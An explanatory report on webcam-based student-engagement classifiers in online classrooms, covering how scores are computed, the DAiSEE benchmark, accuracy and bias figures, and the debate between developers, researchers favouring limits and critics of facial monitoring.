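# Automated student-engagement scores in online classrooms: accuracy, demographic bias and teachers' reliance

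## How a webcam video becomes an engagement score

An engagement classifier is a program that takes video of a student, sometimes with other signals, and assigns a level or number meant to show how engaged the student is. An engagement score is the program's output for one student or one class over a period of time. Computer scientists have worked on these programs for more than a decade. Most of the work concerns online learning because webcams and platform logs are readily available there, according to *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (2026).

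Demand for engagement scores comes from how little teachers can see of their students online. In a classroom, a teacher can see at a glance who is writing and who has fallen asleep. On a video call, students appear in small tiles, some of them dark, and the teacher's slides often cover the rest. Abedi and Khan (2021) write in *Affect-driven Ordinal Engagement Measurement from Video* that tutors find it very difficult to judge engagement in this setting. Khan, Abedi and Colella (2022) add in *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement* that large groups make it harder still. Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues had already proposed real-time feedback for distance teachers in *The Faces of Engagement* (2014). They reasoned that teachers adapt their lessons to how engaged students look, so a program that reproduces this impression is likely to be useful.

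### The parts of engagement

Education researchers usually divide engagement into three parts, following a review of 44 studies by Fredricks and colleagues. Behavioural engagement means taking part by attending, staying on task and following the teacher's directions. Emotional engagement is how the student feels about the work. Cognitive engagement is the student's mental effort, such as focusing attention or using a learning strategy. A student can be high on one part and low on another. For example, Whitehill and colleagues describe students who do their assigned work well but are bored by it, and who therefore rank high on behavioural engagement and low on emotional engagement.

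Of these parts, a webcam captures behaviour best, since eyes on the screen and a head turned away are both visible. It captures emotion only as far as the face shows it, and Booth, Bosch and D'Mello (2023), in *Engagement Detection and Its Applications in Learning*, warn that a neutral expression is a poor guide to focus and that gaze is a limited guide even to visual attention. It captures little of cognitive engagement. Abedi and Khan state that they could not measure it, because that would take knowledge of the lesson and of what the students were saying. In a ten-second video, a student working through a proof in her head may look the same as one planning dinner. Researchers disagree about how much of engagement such a score measures.

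### From frames to a level

Booth and colleagues describe two phases in building and using a classifier, training and deployment. In training, developers collect video of students and ask people to rate the level of engagement in each clip, which becomes the clip's label. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, including any mistaken ones, as closely as possible. In deployment, the trained model estimates engagement in new video without human raters.

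The first step with any video is to find the face and crop the frame to it. This fails surprisingly often. *DAiSEE* (Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2016) traced many wrong classifications to poor lighting, to hair or hands across the face, and to students who turned round when a door opened. Researchers can discard such footage. An earlier version of the same work, *DAISEE* (Gupta, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2016), kept only clips in which the software had found a face in every frame. A system scoring a live class cannot discard footage, so when a student leans out of view, it must show a gap or guess. Booth and colleagues recommend that a model with little data report low confidence along with its guess.

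Next the program reduces each frame to a list of numbers, called features. One approach starts with cues a person could name. Abedi and Khan compute twelve behavioural features per frame: how far the eyes are closed, two coordinates of gaze direction, and nine numbers for the position and tilt of the head and the position of the wrist. Two more features describe emotion, as valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated), and a network trained on facial expressions adds 32 that have no names. When they ranked the nameable features by usefulness, average arousal came first and blink rate second, which fits evidence that people blink less while watching something that matters to them. Gaze direction came last, which is understandable, since a gaze angle means little without knowing what was on the screen at the time.

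The other approach uses features that a model learns from data rather than ones people choose. *ViBED-Net* (Gothwal, Banerjee and Biswas, 2025) takes 60 frames from each ten-second clip and passes each frame through an image-recognition network twice, once cropped to the face and once whole, to include posture and surroundings. Each pass produces 1,028 numbers, none of which a teacher could check against the video as they could a head angle.

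A single frame can mislead. In *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model*, Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) show a clip labelled "very low" in which the student spends much of the time looking away, but one frame alone suggests the opposite. Most classifiers therefore also model changes across frames. Many use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the frames in order and keeps a running summary. In the first tests by Gupta and colleagues, a model of this general kind labelled 57.9% of clips correctly for engagement, against 47.1% for a model that classified frames singly. Still images nevertheless hold a good deal of the information. Whitehill and colleagues found that the average of raters' judgments of separate frames correlated at 0.85 with their judgments of the whole clip.

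The last step turns the summary into a level or a number. A typical classifier computes a probability for each level and returns the most probable one. Abedi and Khan make use of the fact that the levels have an order. With levels numbered 0 to 3, their program estimates three probabilities, that the student is above level 0, above level 1 and above level 2, and obtains the levels in between by subtraction:

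P(level k) = P(above k − 1) − P(above k)

Suppose the three estimates are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40. Level 0 then gets 0.02, level 1 gets 0.08, level 2 gets 0.50 and level 3 gets 0.40. The program returns level 2, and the teacher can't see how close level 3 was unless the display also shows the probabilities. Other systems return a number on a continuous scale. For example, the system in *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) produces an attention score from 1 to 5 every second, using the preceding ten seconds of data. Each computation takes about a twentieth of a second on a data-centre chip, which is fast enough for live use.

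### What reaches the teacher

A teacher dashboard, a display that reports student data during or after class, summarizes these scores. It can alert the teacher when a student's score falls below a threshold, rank students from highest to lowest, or plot the class average as a line on a chart.

Class averages, rankings and alerts all lose information. A class average of 3 may mean that all twenty students scored 3, or that ten scored 4 and ten scored 2, and those two classes need different lessons. A ranking always puts some student last, even when the whole class is absorbed and the gap between first and last is smaller than the classifier's usual error. An alert depends on a threshold that a designer picked.

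In 2021, Hasnine and colleagues built a tool for online classes that extracts emotions from lecture videos and shows them to the instructor. Several newer systems are designed for physical classrooms. *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (2026) describes a pilot in which instructors upload recordings of their classes and receive heatmaps of where students looked, a timeline of each student's posture and visual focus, and written summaries that cite the video frames they are based on. The system in *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (2026) combines its estimates of individual emotions into live charts for the session.

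Classroom cameras and home webcams record students under different conditions, though studies of both use the word "engagement". Classrooms have their own lighting and camera angles, students can face one another, and researchers may add other sensors. Fragkiadakis and colleagues, for example, worked with recordings of 57 students who wore smartwatches in class. Results from one setting do not necessarily apply to the other, and Booth and colleagues cite research in which models trained in one learning context performed worse in another.

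Some programs can infer engagement without a camera, using the page views, skipped video, quiz answers and forum posts that learning platforms record. Booth and colleagues call this approach "sensor-free". It belongs to learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about students to support teaching and learning. *ClassAid* (2026), a system for programming classes, gives the instructor a card for each student and raises an alert when someone finishes a task in under three minutes, since working that fast may mean shallow work. Scores based on logs can miss engagement too, because a student thinking with pencil and paper generates no clicks. Since these scores measure what students did in the software, their accuracy is not evidence for or against scores based on faces.

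### DAiSEE, the usual test

Much of the published evidence on webcam scores comes from one dataset, DAiSEE (Dataset for Affective States in E-Environments). A group at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad built the dataset, which contains 9,068 ten-second webcam clips of 112 people. Li (2026), in *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, still calls it the "de facto benchmark" for the task.

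Gupta and colleagues filmed students watching two videos on a computer, one educational and one recreational, rather than attending a class. The videos lasted 20 minutes in all, and the students could scroll through them as they liked. No teacher was present, and nobody could ask a question. All 112 participants were enrolled students aged 18 to 30, all were Asian, and 80 were men. They were recorded in places such as dorm rooms, crowded laboratories and a library, under three kinds of lighting, so the images are realistically messy. The Hindu's *IIT Hyderabad builds dataset to understand online user-engagement* (2018) describes the participants as volunteers who agreed to share the videos. In the early version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues state that they filmed the students without their knowledge, to keep them from acting for the camera, and asked for consent afterwards.

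For the labels, ten crowd workers rated engagement in each clip as very low, low, high or very high. The scale has no middle option because in trials raters chose "neutral" whenever they were unsure. To remove careless raters, Gupta and colleagues had psychologists rate 1,157 of the clips and dropped every worker who agreed too little with them. They also dropped clips with fewer than four ratings left, which cut the collection from 12,583 clips to 9,068. A statistical procedure then estimated how often each remaining worker erred and combined the votes accordingly. The resulting labels matched the psychologists' on 70% of the clips that both groups had rated.

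Raters put 61 of DAiSEE's clips at very low engagement, 459 at low, 4,477 at high and 4,071 at very high, so 94% are in the top two levels. Teachers mainly want a classifier to notice students who have drifted off, but only 520 clips are rated low or very low. Researchers set aside 1,784 clips for testing, and only four of those are labelled very low. The labels also differ by gender, with women rated higher on average.

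*Do I Have Your Attention* (2023) introduced another dataset, EngageNet, which covers 127 people and uses three expert raters instead of a crowd. Khan and colleagues found a shortage of disengaged students in almost all of the 30 datasets they reviewed.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Accuracy is the share of clips for which the classifier's level matches the label. Abedi and Khan's best model classified 1,202 of the 1,784 test clips correctly, an accuracy of 67.4%. Gothwal and colleagues later reported 73.43%.

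The 67.4% accuracy is best judged against the majority baseline, which is the accuracy reached by always giving the most common label. In the DAiSEE test set, 882 of the 1,784 clips are labelled "high", so a program that gave every clip that label without analysing the video would be 49.4% accurate. The 67.4% result is 18 percentage points higher.

Kappa builds this kind of correction into the measure. It compares the agreement observed, p_o, with the agreement p_e that chance would produce if model and raters used each level as often as they do but without regard to the clip:

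kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The counts that Abedi and Khan published give an observed agreement (p_o) of 0.674 and an expected chance agreement (p_e) of 0.470, so kappa is 0.204 / 0.530, or about 0.39. Many papers use a weighted kappa, which penalizes an error of two levels more than an error of one, so values from different papers may not be comparable. Human raters don't agree perfectly either. Whitehill and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.56 between human raters on a four-level scale, and 0.96 when the raters only had to tell low engagement from high.

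Mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average distance between score and label. If three clips have the labels 1, 2 and 3 and the classifier returns 2, 2 and 1, the distances are 1, 0 and 2, and the MAE is 1. Over the whole DAiSEE test set, Abedi and Khan's model has an MAE of 0.34 of a level. Always answering "high" would give an MAE of only 0.51, so MAE needs a baseline as much as accuracy does. The attention model of Fragkiadakis and colleagues has an MAE of 0.283 on its five-point scale, but how good that is depends on how widely the labels are spread.

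| On the 1,784 DAiSEE test clips | Abedi and Khan's best model | Always answering "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.4% | 49.4% |
| Kappa (unweighted) | 0.39 | 0 |
| MAE, in levels | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Clips labelled low or very low that the program places in those two levels | 23 of 88 | 0 of 88 |

*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) used single frames from 300 DAiSEE clips to test five general-purpose models that accept images and text. All five were released before 2026, and none was trained for this task. With one prompt, one model labelled all 300 clips "high". Its accuracy was 35.3%, because 106 of the clips had that label, and its kappa was 0. Labelling every clip in the full test set "high" would have given an accuracy of 49.4%. GPT-4o refused 98% of the requests to describe a student's face. The researchers' software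 recorded every refusal as "high", and the resulting accuracy was 36%.

No model in that study scored a kappa above about 0.10 on individual students. Two of them reached roughly 0.6 on photographs of whole physical classrooms, but the researchers had computed those labels from visible acts, which are easier to detect in a picture. A raised hand counted as high engagement and a phone as none.

Accuracy is still the usual measure, and Li notes that most earlier work on DAiSEE reports nothing else. A single percentage can hide the failure that matters most to a teacher, which is missing the students who are least engaged. Gothwal and colleagues' model was 73.43% accurate overall but found only a quarter of the clips labelled very low engagement. On the standard test set, that would be one clip out of four, too few to conclude much either way.

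### Overestimation and underestimation

An overestimation is a score above the student's true engagement, and an underestimation is a score below it. Tests can only approximate these errors because they compare the score with a label rather than with true engagement. Across all four levels, Abedi and Khan's model scored 314 clips below their labels and 268 above, but most of those errors were between "high" and "very high", a difference that few teachers would act on.

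An alert would probably be triggered by a score in the lower two of the four levels. With that cutoff, the model rates 65 of the 88 disengaged clips as engaged and only 13 of the 1,696 engaged clips as disengaged. A teacher relying on such alerts would miss about three quarters of the disengaged moments, and roughly one alert in three would be false.

If the classifier underestimates a student's engagement, the teacher may call on someone who was following, think less of him, or abandon an explanation that was working. If it overestimates engagement, the teacher carries on, and a student who has stopped following gets no help. Thiering and colleagues predict the same for whole classes, with teachers growing frustrated with groups that the classifier scores too low and failing to step in with groups that it scores too high, but they did not observe any teachers. A teacher can check a false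 alert in a few seconds by asking the named student a question. An overestimation produces no alert, so nothing on the screen prompts the teacher to check.

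## Three views on scoring students from webcam video

A classifier that misses most disengaged students may still find a few whom the teacher would have overlooked. People disagree about whether this justifies scoring every student's face. Developers, and some of the teachers who use their products, want teachers to see the scores. Several researchers in the field would permit scores only within limits, but they differ on what the limits should be. Human rights organizations and other critics oppose scoring students' faces at all. Much of the writing from all three groups concerns physical classrooms or emotion recognition in general, so it applies only partly to live online classes.

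### The case for showing scores to teachers

Viola Lam, a former teacher, told CNN (2021) that she used to learn that some students were struggling only when their exam results arrived, by which time "it's too late". In 2017 she launched 4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong platform on which schoolchildren do tests and homework while their computer or tablet camera tracks points on their faces. The program infers emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger, and reports to teachers on each student's motivation, strengths and weaknesses. The number of Hong Kong schools using it rose from 34 to 83 in about a year as lessons moved online. Lam says it can make the virtual classroom as good as the real one, or better.

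Her claim that it could be better rests on the limits of a teacher's attention. In a lesson with forty students, a teacher can speak individually to only a few, and those who ask for help are likely to get most of that time. Software can follow every face at once, so it might direct the teacher to a student who is lost but hasn't said so. *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora, 2025) reports that teachers who used its system could notice disengagement or anxiety early, even when students had not mentioned it. Some teachers adjusted workloads during midterm exams after the system reported stress.

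Developers of tools for online classes aim to tell teachers more about how their students are doing. Zhou, Gong and Ying, in *Framework Design of Expression Concentration Feedback System in the Online Classroom*, write that online teachers "cannot fully understand the status of students". In 2022 Intel and Classroom Technologies announced a tool for Class, a program that runs on top of Zoom. Intel says the tool detects boredom, distraction and confusion from students' faces and from how they use the lesson material. Michael Chasen, the head of Classroom Technologies, told reporters that the tool was meant to give teachers "additional insights to allow them to better communicate", according to HotHardware's *Intel Sparks AI Ethics Uproar Over Tech That Deciphers Student Body Language*. Both companies say they do not mean to judge or penalize students, TechRadar reports.

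Supporters can fairly ask critics to compare the scores with teachers' other sources of information. Whitehill and colleagues list the weaknesses of the usual methods. Students filling in a questionnaire may think it cool to claim boredom or embarrassing to admit it, and they remember the beginning and end of a lesson better than the middle. Observers' checklists often give credit for sitting quietly and arriving on time, which show obedience more than engagement. Both methods take a lot of work, and neither measures engagement minute by minute. People are also poor at reading emotions from faces. Pascale Fung, who directs an AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told CNN that software might identify complex emotions such as anxiety 60% or 70% of the time, and that most people do no better.

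A supporter can also accept a high error rate if the errors do little harm. About two in three alerts from Abedi and Khan's model would be right, so a teacher who acted on them would get nearly two chances to help for each unnecessary question to a student who was following. The benefit would be smaller than this ratio suggests, since the teacher would have spotted some of the struggling students unaided.

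### The gains that developers report

The most detailed evidence of a benefit comes from Gutiérrez and colleagues, who tested their system with 150 students and 20 teachers in hybrid courses at a university in Ecuador. The system estimated students' emotions from their faces, their voices and what they wrote on Moodle, the course platform. It sent reports to teachers, and recommendations and encouraging messages to students.

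The researchers compared records from one full semester before the system was introduced with records from a full semester after. Participation, counted from forum activity, submitted assignments and requests for feedback, rose from 67.5% to 77.6%. Average final grades rose from 71.2% to 79.7%. The paper reports gains of 15% and 12%, which are relative increases. The absolute increases are 10.1 and 8.5 percentage points.

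The comparison had no control group, so easier exams or more generous marking in the second semester could also explain the higher grades. The average grade rose by more than one standard deviation, which was 7.4 points before the system was introduced. That would be an extraordinary result for any change in teaching, which is itself a reason for caution. Even if the system did raise grades, the teachers' reports may not have been the cause, because students also received messages inside Moodle, where the researchers counted participation.

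Gutiérrez and colleagues also found that students whose main detected emotion was motivation averaged 85% in their courses, while frustrated students averaged 65%. They take this as a sign that emotions affect performance, but low marks could equally cause frustration.

Jie and Li (2026), in *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*, report larger changes in online university classes. Their system combines images, sound and text. It alerts instructors and gives students personal recommendations. They report 3.01 times more interaction between students in a 30-minute interval and a 9.97% improvement in performance. In the abstract, they do not state what they compared these classes with or how they measured performance. Their 93.3% accuracy figure is for recognizing emotions, which is a different task from judging engagement.

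Lam says students who have used 4 Little Trees do 10% better in exams. CNN's article gives no method for that figure. The platform also adapts its exercises to gaps in each student's knowledge, which could raise marks even without the camera. None of these three results isolates what a teacher gains from seeing a score.

### The case for limits

In *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) built engagement classifiers but do not want schools to use them for monitoring. They recorded lessons at a German secondary school for a month and a half and had observers rate the engagement of 15 students. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best classifiers reached 0.62 for Grade 8 and 0.72 for Grade 12.

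Sümer and colleagues want to use engagement classifiers for research. Someone studying whether students pay more attention in group work than in lectures must now have trained observers watch many hours of video, which keeps studies small. A classifier could do the rating instead. Misjudging a student for a minute would not harm the student, because nobody acts on the score. Sümer and colleagues would have the software delete the raw video immediately and keep only data about the group, so that nobody could trace a score back to a student. They grant that a live display might improve teaching, but they "strongly oppose" using one to monitor real classrooms, both for ethical reasons and because nobody has the data to rule out harm to students' motivation and learning.

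Thiering and colleagues would go further and give teachers feedback in online classes, if developers first deal with bias. They hold developers responsible for checking how a system affects each demographic group. Their concern comes from DAiSEE, where raters gave women higher engagement labels. They doubt that anyone can tell whether the raters were biased or the women were more engaged. They conclude that an ideal classifier would give every group the same distribution of scores, a requirement known as demographic parity. But if the women were in fact more engaged, such a classifier would underestimate their engagement.

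Fragkiadakis and colleagues, who worked with recordings from physical classrooms, would instead measure the classifier's error separately for each group, since an overall average can hide high error for one group. They would also repeat the check on several sets of students whom the classifier has never seen. In their own work, a correction that narrowed the differences between groups during development did not reliably do so for new students.

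Other proposed limits concern consent and the teacher's role. Fung says that developers must get parents' consent and explain where the data will go. Companies tend to say that the teacher decides and that the score is one more piece of information. This safeguard is weaker online than it sounds, because a teacher needs other evidence about a student to overrule his score, and she is using the score because she can't see him well. She would have to ask him, and a high score gives her no reason to ask.

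### Class averages in place of individual scores

A common compromise is to show the teacher a score for the class and none for individuals. Sümer and colleagues would store only group data, and the teachers' reports in the Ecuadorian trial described the class as a whole. The proposal has a statistical advantage as well as a privacy one. If each student's score has a typical random error s, and the errors are independent, then the error in the average of n students is

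s / √n

If a classifier's score for each student is typically off by 0.8 of a level, the average for a class of 25 is typically off by only 0.16. A classifier too unreliable to judge one student might therefore measure the average engagement of a whole class fairly well.

Errors that many students share do not cancel in this way. Suppose a classifier scores women 0.4 of a level too high and men correctly. The average score will be 0.32 too high for a class with 20 women and 5 men, but only 0.08 too high for a class with 5 women and 20 men. If the two classes are equally engaged, the first will still appear more engaged by about a quarter of a level. Thiering and colleagues worry about this kind of misjudged class, so averaging does not remove the need to check scores by group.

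Averages can also reveal individual scores, at least in small classes. If ten students average 3.0 and the average rises to 3.2 when one leaves the call, that student's score was 1.2, provided the others' scores stayed the same. A system with a class-level display may also keep individual records. The smart-classroom system in *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* recognizes each enrolled student's face and records their arrival time before it estimates the emotions for its session charts. Gutiérrez and colleagues avoid some of these problems by keeping the images on students' own devices, but their sample screen for instructors shows a single forum post with the emotion detected in it, and a teacher may well recognize who wrote the post even without a name.

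For supporters of scoring, the main drawback of averaging is that it loses much of the information they wanted about individual students. A falling average can prompt a teacher to explain a step again, but it can't show her which student stopped following twenty minutes ago, and one student barely changes the average in a class of thirty. The student timelines in *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* keep that detail, but Sümer and colleagues want to prevent that sort of record.

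### The case against scoring faces

Opponents object to inferring students' mental states from their faces, to the effect of monitoring on students, and to monitoring itself. They often raise these objections together, but a more accurate classifier would address only the first.

ARTICLE 19, an organization that defends freedom of expression, calls emotion recognition "pseudoscientific" and campaigns against its design, sale and use. It investigated the technology in Chinese schools, among other places, and recommends a worldwide ban, according to Privacy International's *Emotion recognition deployed in China's schools*. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for ARTICLE 19 and the digital rights network EDRi, criticized the European Union's draft AI law for treating most emotion recognition as low-risk. They argue that the technology rests on flawed assumptions and that regulating it as an ordinary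 product would give it unearned legitimacy. The final law bans most uses of emotion recognition in education.

Part of this criticism does not apply to classifiers that use only posture and gaze and make no claim about emotion. But an argument by the Chinese blogger Ye Kefei, excerpted in China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), applies to them too. Ye was writing about cameras that Nanjing University reportedly installed in its lecture halls to measure the share of students with their heads up. Ye points out that a student looking down may be concentrating on a textbook, while one looking straight ahead may be thinking about something else.

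Some teachers doubt that students' faces reveal much. Dancey, a senior lecturer at the University of Illinois Chicago, says in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that undergraduates' faces typically communicate little, least of all that they haven't understood. Dancey asks students to write down their "muddiest point", the idea they still find hardest, and then discusses the answers with the class. Because everyone writes, this also reaches quiet students. But it comes after the explanation, and a student who stopped listening early may not know what to write.

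The objection about behaviour is that students who know a camera is scoring them will try to look engaged. Ye expects them to become preoccupied with posture and to avoid looking puzzled or pausing to think, though both are ordinary parts of learning. Uguz (2025), in *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy*, describes a trial in China in which thousands of schoolchildren wore headbands meant to detect from brain signals who was paying less attention. Uguz writes that the devices pushed children to be attentive or at least to "pretend". A student on a webcam would face similar pressure, although the headbands were a different technology used in a physical classroom. DAiSEE's builders filmed in secret to avoid this effect.

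Better accuracy would help only a little here. A classifier that could distinguish real engagement from pretense would make pretending pointless, but it would not make students less anxious about being watched and might make them more anxious. A good result on recordings of unsuspecting people also doesn't show how well a program will do once students know what raises their scores.

The third objection is that a student's attention and feelings are her own business unless she chooses to share them. It would apply even if every score were right and nobody changed their behaviour. Ye describes a university as a place for "trust-based, non-coercive intellectual exchange between adults", and sees scoring as incompatible with that. ARTICLE 19 appeals to people's freedom to hold and express opinions. Privacy International's *Psychologist-trained emotion detection software* reports that critics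 of the Intel tool feared for students' privacy and their relationships with teachers. On this view, accuracy makes scoring worse, because only a correct score reveals something true about the student.

Supporters can reply that teachers have always watched their students' faces and that nobody thinks this wrongs the students. The comparison is weaker for a program that, unlike a teacher glancing round a room, examines every face continuously, may keep a record, and watches students in their own bedrooms.

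Some people who object on these grounds don't want a ban. Another of the China Digital Times articles, from a WeChat account called "Words that sting", accepts that universities may have good reasons to want better attendance and attention. Its author objects that the university imposed the system without asking students and staff. Real consent would resolve that complaint, so the author's position is close to that of people who accept scoring within limits. Consent would not resolve Ye's complaint, which is about what scoring does to a university.

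### Five questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement turns on facts that studies could settle, and some of it does not.

1. Does the score measure engagement? Good evidence that it does would remove ARTICLE 19's charge of pseudoscience and leave the objections about behaviour and privacy where they were. Evidence that it mostly measures posture should move developers such as Lam, who promise to find students in difficulty. Whitehill and colleagues have a second line of defence, since they set out to estimate only how engaged a student appears. They would then need to show that teachers help students by responding to appearances.

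2. Does it err more for some groups than for others, and can developers correct this? Thiering and colleagues make their support depend on the answer. If large differences persist after correction, they would have to oppose use in class, and class averages would not rescue the idea. Lam trains her software on faces that match the students' demographics and expects ethnically mixed communities to be harder, so the same finding should at least narrow where she sells it. Equal errors would not win over people who object to monitoring as such.

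3. What do teachers do with the score? Supporters assume that a teacher who sees a low score will help the student. If teachers ignore scores, or think less of students who get low ones, then even an accurate classifier fails on the supporters' own terms. If teachers accept scores without checking them, the safeguard of a teacher who decides disappears too. A careful trial that found better learning and no loss of motivation would answer the practical half of Sümer and colleagues' objection to classroom monitoring, but not the ethical half.

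4. Do errors grow over time? Thiering and colleagues expect the harm from biased feedback to accumulate. A student who scores too low might get less encouragement, lose interest and come to deserve the score. If this happens, a check before release is not enough, and those who favour limits would have to require checks for as long as a school uses the system. If teachers' questions correct most errors within a lesson, supporters can tolerate a fairly inaccurate classifier.

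5. Can students consent to scoring, and do they trust it? In the Ecuadorian trial, students rated their confidence in the system's privacy at 4.4 out of 5, but all of them had already agreed to take part and could withdraw. If students elsewhere could refuse as freely, the author of "Words that sting" would have little left to object to. If they can't safely refuse a teacher who also grades them, then consent protects nobody, and people who rely on it as a limit have reason to join the opponents. Those who think that scoring wrongs students even when it is accurate would give ground only if students themselves, with a real choice, asked for it.

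## Does the score measure engagement?

For an engagement score to measure engagement, the raters' labels must reflect how engaged the students were, and the classifier must reproduce those labels from the video. Accuracy figures measure only how well the classifier matches the labels, including any that are wrong.

The evidence so far suggests that labels provide modest information about engagement and that classifiers recover part of it. The link to learning is weaker, since two studies compared automated scores with students' test results after a session and neither found a significant correlation.

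### What the labels record

Researchers do not agree on what raters should look for. In the 30 datasets that Khan and colleagues reviewed, all from computer-based learning, some builders had raters judge emotion and others behaviour, and one counted mind-wandering as disengagement. Most used a single rating without explaining which parts of engagement it covered. Raters judged anything from one frame to half an hour of video at a time, using a continuous scale or one with two to six levels. Very few builders used a scale that psychologists had validated by testing whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Accuracy figures from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

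The same act can count as engagement or disengagement, depending on the instructions raters are given. Whitehill and colleagues filmed students playing memory and logic games on an iPad, and told raters to give the lowest level to anyone who looked round the room or at another person. Goldberg, Sümer and colleagues (2021), in *Attentive or Not?*, filmed university seminars and put students who asked questions or explained the material to others at the top of their scale. A student who turns to another person to answer a question would get the lowest rating in the first study and one of the highest in the second.

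Khan and colleagues report that most non-expert raters were untrained students or freelancers, and that the raters of one dataset received no guidance on what "engagement" meant. Other methods are stricter. The Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol, a method for observing students working at computers, requires observers to reach a kappa above 0.6 before they take part. The Human Expert Labeling Process gives raters the sound and a recording of the student's screen as well as the video, so they can check whether a student staring at the screen has the lesson open. But a classifier given only the webcam video would then have to reproduce judgments based partly on evidence it lacks.

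Clip length also affects how well raters agree. In a pilot by Whitehill and colleagues, two raters who scored 60-second clips reached a kappa of 0.39, while seven raters who scored ten-second clips reached 0.68. Raters found the longer clips difficult because a student might look bored at the start and absorbed at the end. Ten seconds is short enough to avoid most such changes, but it gives raters little chance to tell whether a student has paused to think or stopped paying attention.

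Raters can agree closely and still be wrong about how engaged a student is. Whitehill and colleagues turned off the sound and asked raters only how engaged each student appeared, because guessing at what was "really" going on made the task too open-ended. In single frames, a student who happened to be blinking got the lowest level. Raters following such rules can all judge a student to be engaged because she faces the screen with her eyes open, even if her mind is elsewhere.

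Disagreement among people also limits what accuracy on DAiSEE can show. The crowd's labels matched psychologists' ratings on 70% of the clips both groups rated, and the best classifiers now match the crowd's labels on 67% to 73% of test clips. The clips differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a classifier that gains a few more percentage points may be learning this crowd's labelling habits. Thiering and colleagues want a separate group of people to re-rate a sample of the clips, since nobody has established how accurately a person can label them.

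### Ratings, self-reports and test results

Researchers can check labels against students' self-reports and test scores. Goldberg and colleagues did both with 52 students in three in-person statistics seminars, all taught by the same person. Raters watched one student at a time and moved a joystick between −2, for disrupting the class, and +2, for the most active participation. Afterwards, students reported how hard they had tried to understand the material, how absorbed they had been and how interesting they had found it, and took a short test on the topic.

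The researchers then trained a classifier on the ratings, using gaze, head position and facial expression. They could do this for only 30 students, because laptops, water bottles and classmates hid the other students' faces. The table shows how the raters' and the classifier's averages correlated with the other measures. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

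| Correlation with | Raters, all 52 students | Raters, the 30 with visible faces | Classifier using gaze and head position, the same 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported cognitive engagement | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Self-reported involvement | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Self-reported interest | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Knowledge test | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

The raters saw only behaviour, yet their ratings correlated at 0.60 with students' own accounts of their mental effort. The three self-reports together accounted for 43% of the variation in the raters' ratings between students. This is good evidence that careful observers can detect engagement to some extent, at least when they average over a session of 30 to 45 minutes, but it does not show that they can judge it from ten seconds of behaviour.

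The link between ratings and test scores was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.30, so ratings accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores. The link narrowly held when Goldberg and colleagues controlled for school grades, cognitive ability and interest in the subject. Students' reports of their own cognitive engagement correlated with test scores at only 0.12, but their reports of interest correlated at 0.42, higher than the raters' figure. The researchers gave the knowledge test only after the session, so they could not separate what students learned there from what they already knew.

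Among these 30 students, the classifier's scores had no detectable relation to the test, and the human ratings had hardly any. With so few students, the true correlation for the classifier could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3, so the result neither supports nor refutes a claim that the score tracks learning.

Whitehill and colleagues gave students a three-minute test of the card game Set before and after 35 minutes of training on Set and other games. For the 21 students in this analysis, the share of video frames that raters placed at the highest engagement level had a correlation of 0.47 with the final test score. The first test score was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.44. Whitehill and colleagues present this as a sign that engagement visible in the face predicts performance.

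The same share of frames correlated even more strongly, at 0.57, with the test that students took before the training began, and engagement during the training can't have raised that score. A likelier explanation, which Whitehill and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who are already good at a game look more absorbed when they play it. Once the researchers allowed for the first test, the correlation with the final test fell to 0.29, which could easily be chance in a group this small. The classifier's own estimates correlated significantly with the first test (0.64) but not with the final one (0.27).

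Neither the raters' labels nor the classifier's estimates correlated significantly with how much students improved. Whitehill and colleagues suggest that strong players had less room to improve, so going from 10 sets to 11 may be harder than going from 1 to 2. They found a correlation of 0.44 with improvement after rescaling both measures, but they had tried many rescalings and advise readers not to rely on the result. They also rarely saw a student disengaged for long, which makes any effect of disengagement hard to detect. With 21 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

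The correlation with earlier scores could be of some use. If students who know less tend to look less engaged, a low engagement score may point the teacher to someone who needs help. But a short quiz would identify the same student more directly and show which part of the material they had not understood.

### What faces and posture can reveal

The best-known scientific objection to inferring mental states from faces comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), in which Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed research on the common belief that each emotion has its own facial expression. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But angry people often do something else, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Expressions also vary with culture, situation and person. Barrett and colleagues conclude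 that nobody can confidently infer an emotion from a facial movement alone. By this argument, a student frowning at a screen may be confused, concentrating or squinting at small print, and a program that detects only the frown has no sound basis for deciding which.

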